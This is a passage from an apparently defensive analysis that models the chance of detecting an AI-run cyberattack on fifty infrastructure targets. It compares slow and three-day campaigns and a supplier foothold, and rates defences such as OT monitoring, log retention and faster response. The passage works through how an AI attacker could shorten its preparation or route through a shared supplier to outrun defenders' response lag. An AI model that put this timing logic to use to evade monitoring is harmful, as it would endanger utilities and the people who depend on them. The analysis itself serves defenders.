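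Correlation between the footholds' detection risks changes the slow cases less than the fast ones. Suppose the AI's methods are equally likely to have the espionage detection rate or a tenth of it, and that the same rate applies to every target. In Case A, the chance of a timely discovery falls only to about 93 percent, because even at the lower rate the AI accumulates thousands of foothold-days. In the mixed strike, it falls from 93 to 58 percent. In Case B, the chance of any discovery falls from 57 to 33 percent, though any discovery would come too late.

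A shared supplier could give the attacker access to many targets at once, but it can also bring back the long wait that Case B avoids. NotPetya's makers held their foothold at a software supplier for at least 74 days. If an AI did the same and then spent three days inside its fifty targets, then at the espionage rate, defenders would have a 33 percent chance of finding the supplier's foothold at least a week before the strike. That chance is lower than for the mixed strike, but a discovery at the supplier could expose every target.

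An attacker whose footholds all depend on one AI provider faces a different risk. If the provider had a 5 percent chance of noticing the work on each target, it would have a 92 percent chance of noticing the work on at least one of fifty targets. It could then block the attacker's accounts much faster than fifty victims could clean up their networks, which might stop unfinished preparations even within a three-day window.

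### Which defences change the result

Better detection helps little if nobody can act on it before the strike. The next table again uses the three-day window from Cases B and C. The higher detection rates could come from a more conspicuous attacker or from better monitoring, which have the same effect in the formula.

| Response lag | Timely discovery at the espionage rate (%) | At five times that rate (%) | At ten times that rate (%) |
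|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 25 | 76 | 94 |
| 1 day | 43 | 94 | 99.7 |
| 12 hours | 51 | 97 | over 99.9 |

AI could improve both numbers, as Hugging Face's quick detection and analysis suggest. Booz Allen reports that its countermeasures cut AI attackers' success by more than 95 percent in tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. If that held in practice, an attacker who could otherwise enter all fifty networks would enter two or three. But Booz Allen sells these countermeasures, and a small water utility may never install them.

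Most ordinary security measures change one or two of the inputs.

| Measure | Main input it changes | Effect on slow preparation | Effect on three-day preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs for longer | Share of discoveries that expose the campaign | Helps investigators trace old entries | Very little |
| Monitoring network devices and OT traffic | Detection rate | More discoveries, and earlier ones | None unless the lag is under three days |
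| Sharing warnings faster | Response lag, and the share that expose the campaign | A modest gain | Large, if the lag falls below three days |
| Stronger barriers around OT | Preparation time | More foothold-days | Can make the window longer than the lag |

Longer log retention helps mainly against patient attackers, because in a three-day campaign every entry is still in the logs. By the end of Case A, the attacker had entered 20 of its 50 targets more than 90 days earlier, so standard 90-day logs would no longer contain those entries. If longer retention doubled the share of discoveries that expose the campaign, from a quarter to a half, the chance of timely exposure in Case A would rise from 16 to 29 percent at the very low SolarWinds rate.

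Monitoring network devices such as routers and firewalls is useful because many of them, like many industrial controllers, cannot run the security software that companies put on ordinary computers. Better monitoring would help most against the mixed strike, where the intrusions at power and water companies have to stay undetected for weeks. Against a three-day strike, defenders would also have to respond faster.

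Software can send warnings in minutes, but recipients still have to decide what to do. A utility is more likely to act within a day if it has agreed in advance which connections it will cut and has practised running its plant by hand. Repairs are slower. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. He expects more software updates and unsupported products, which would add to these companies' workload.

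Barriers between office networks and machinery work even before anyone notices an intruder. In the *Synthetic APTs* tests, AI agents failed in all ten runs on the network with much stronger internal barriers. If such barriers added a week of work to every target in Case B, the preparation window would grow from three days to ten. At the espionage rate, the chance of a timely discovery would rise from zero to 57 percent, even if detection and response did not improve.
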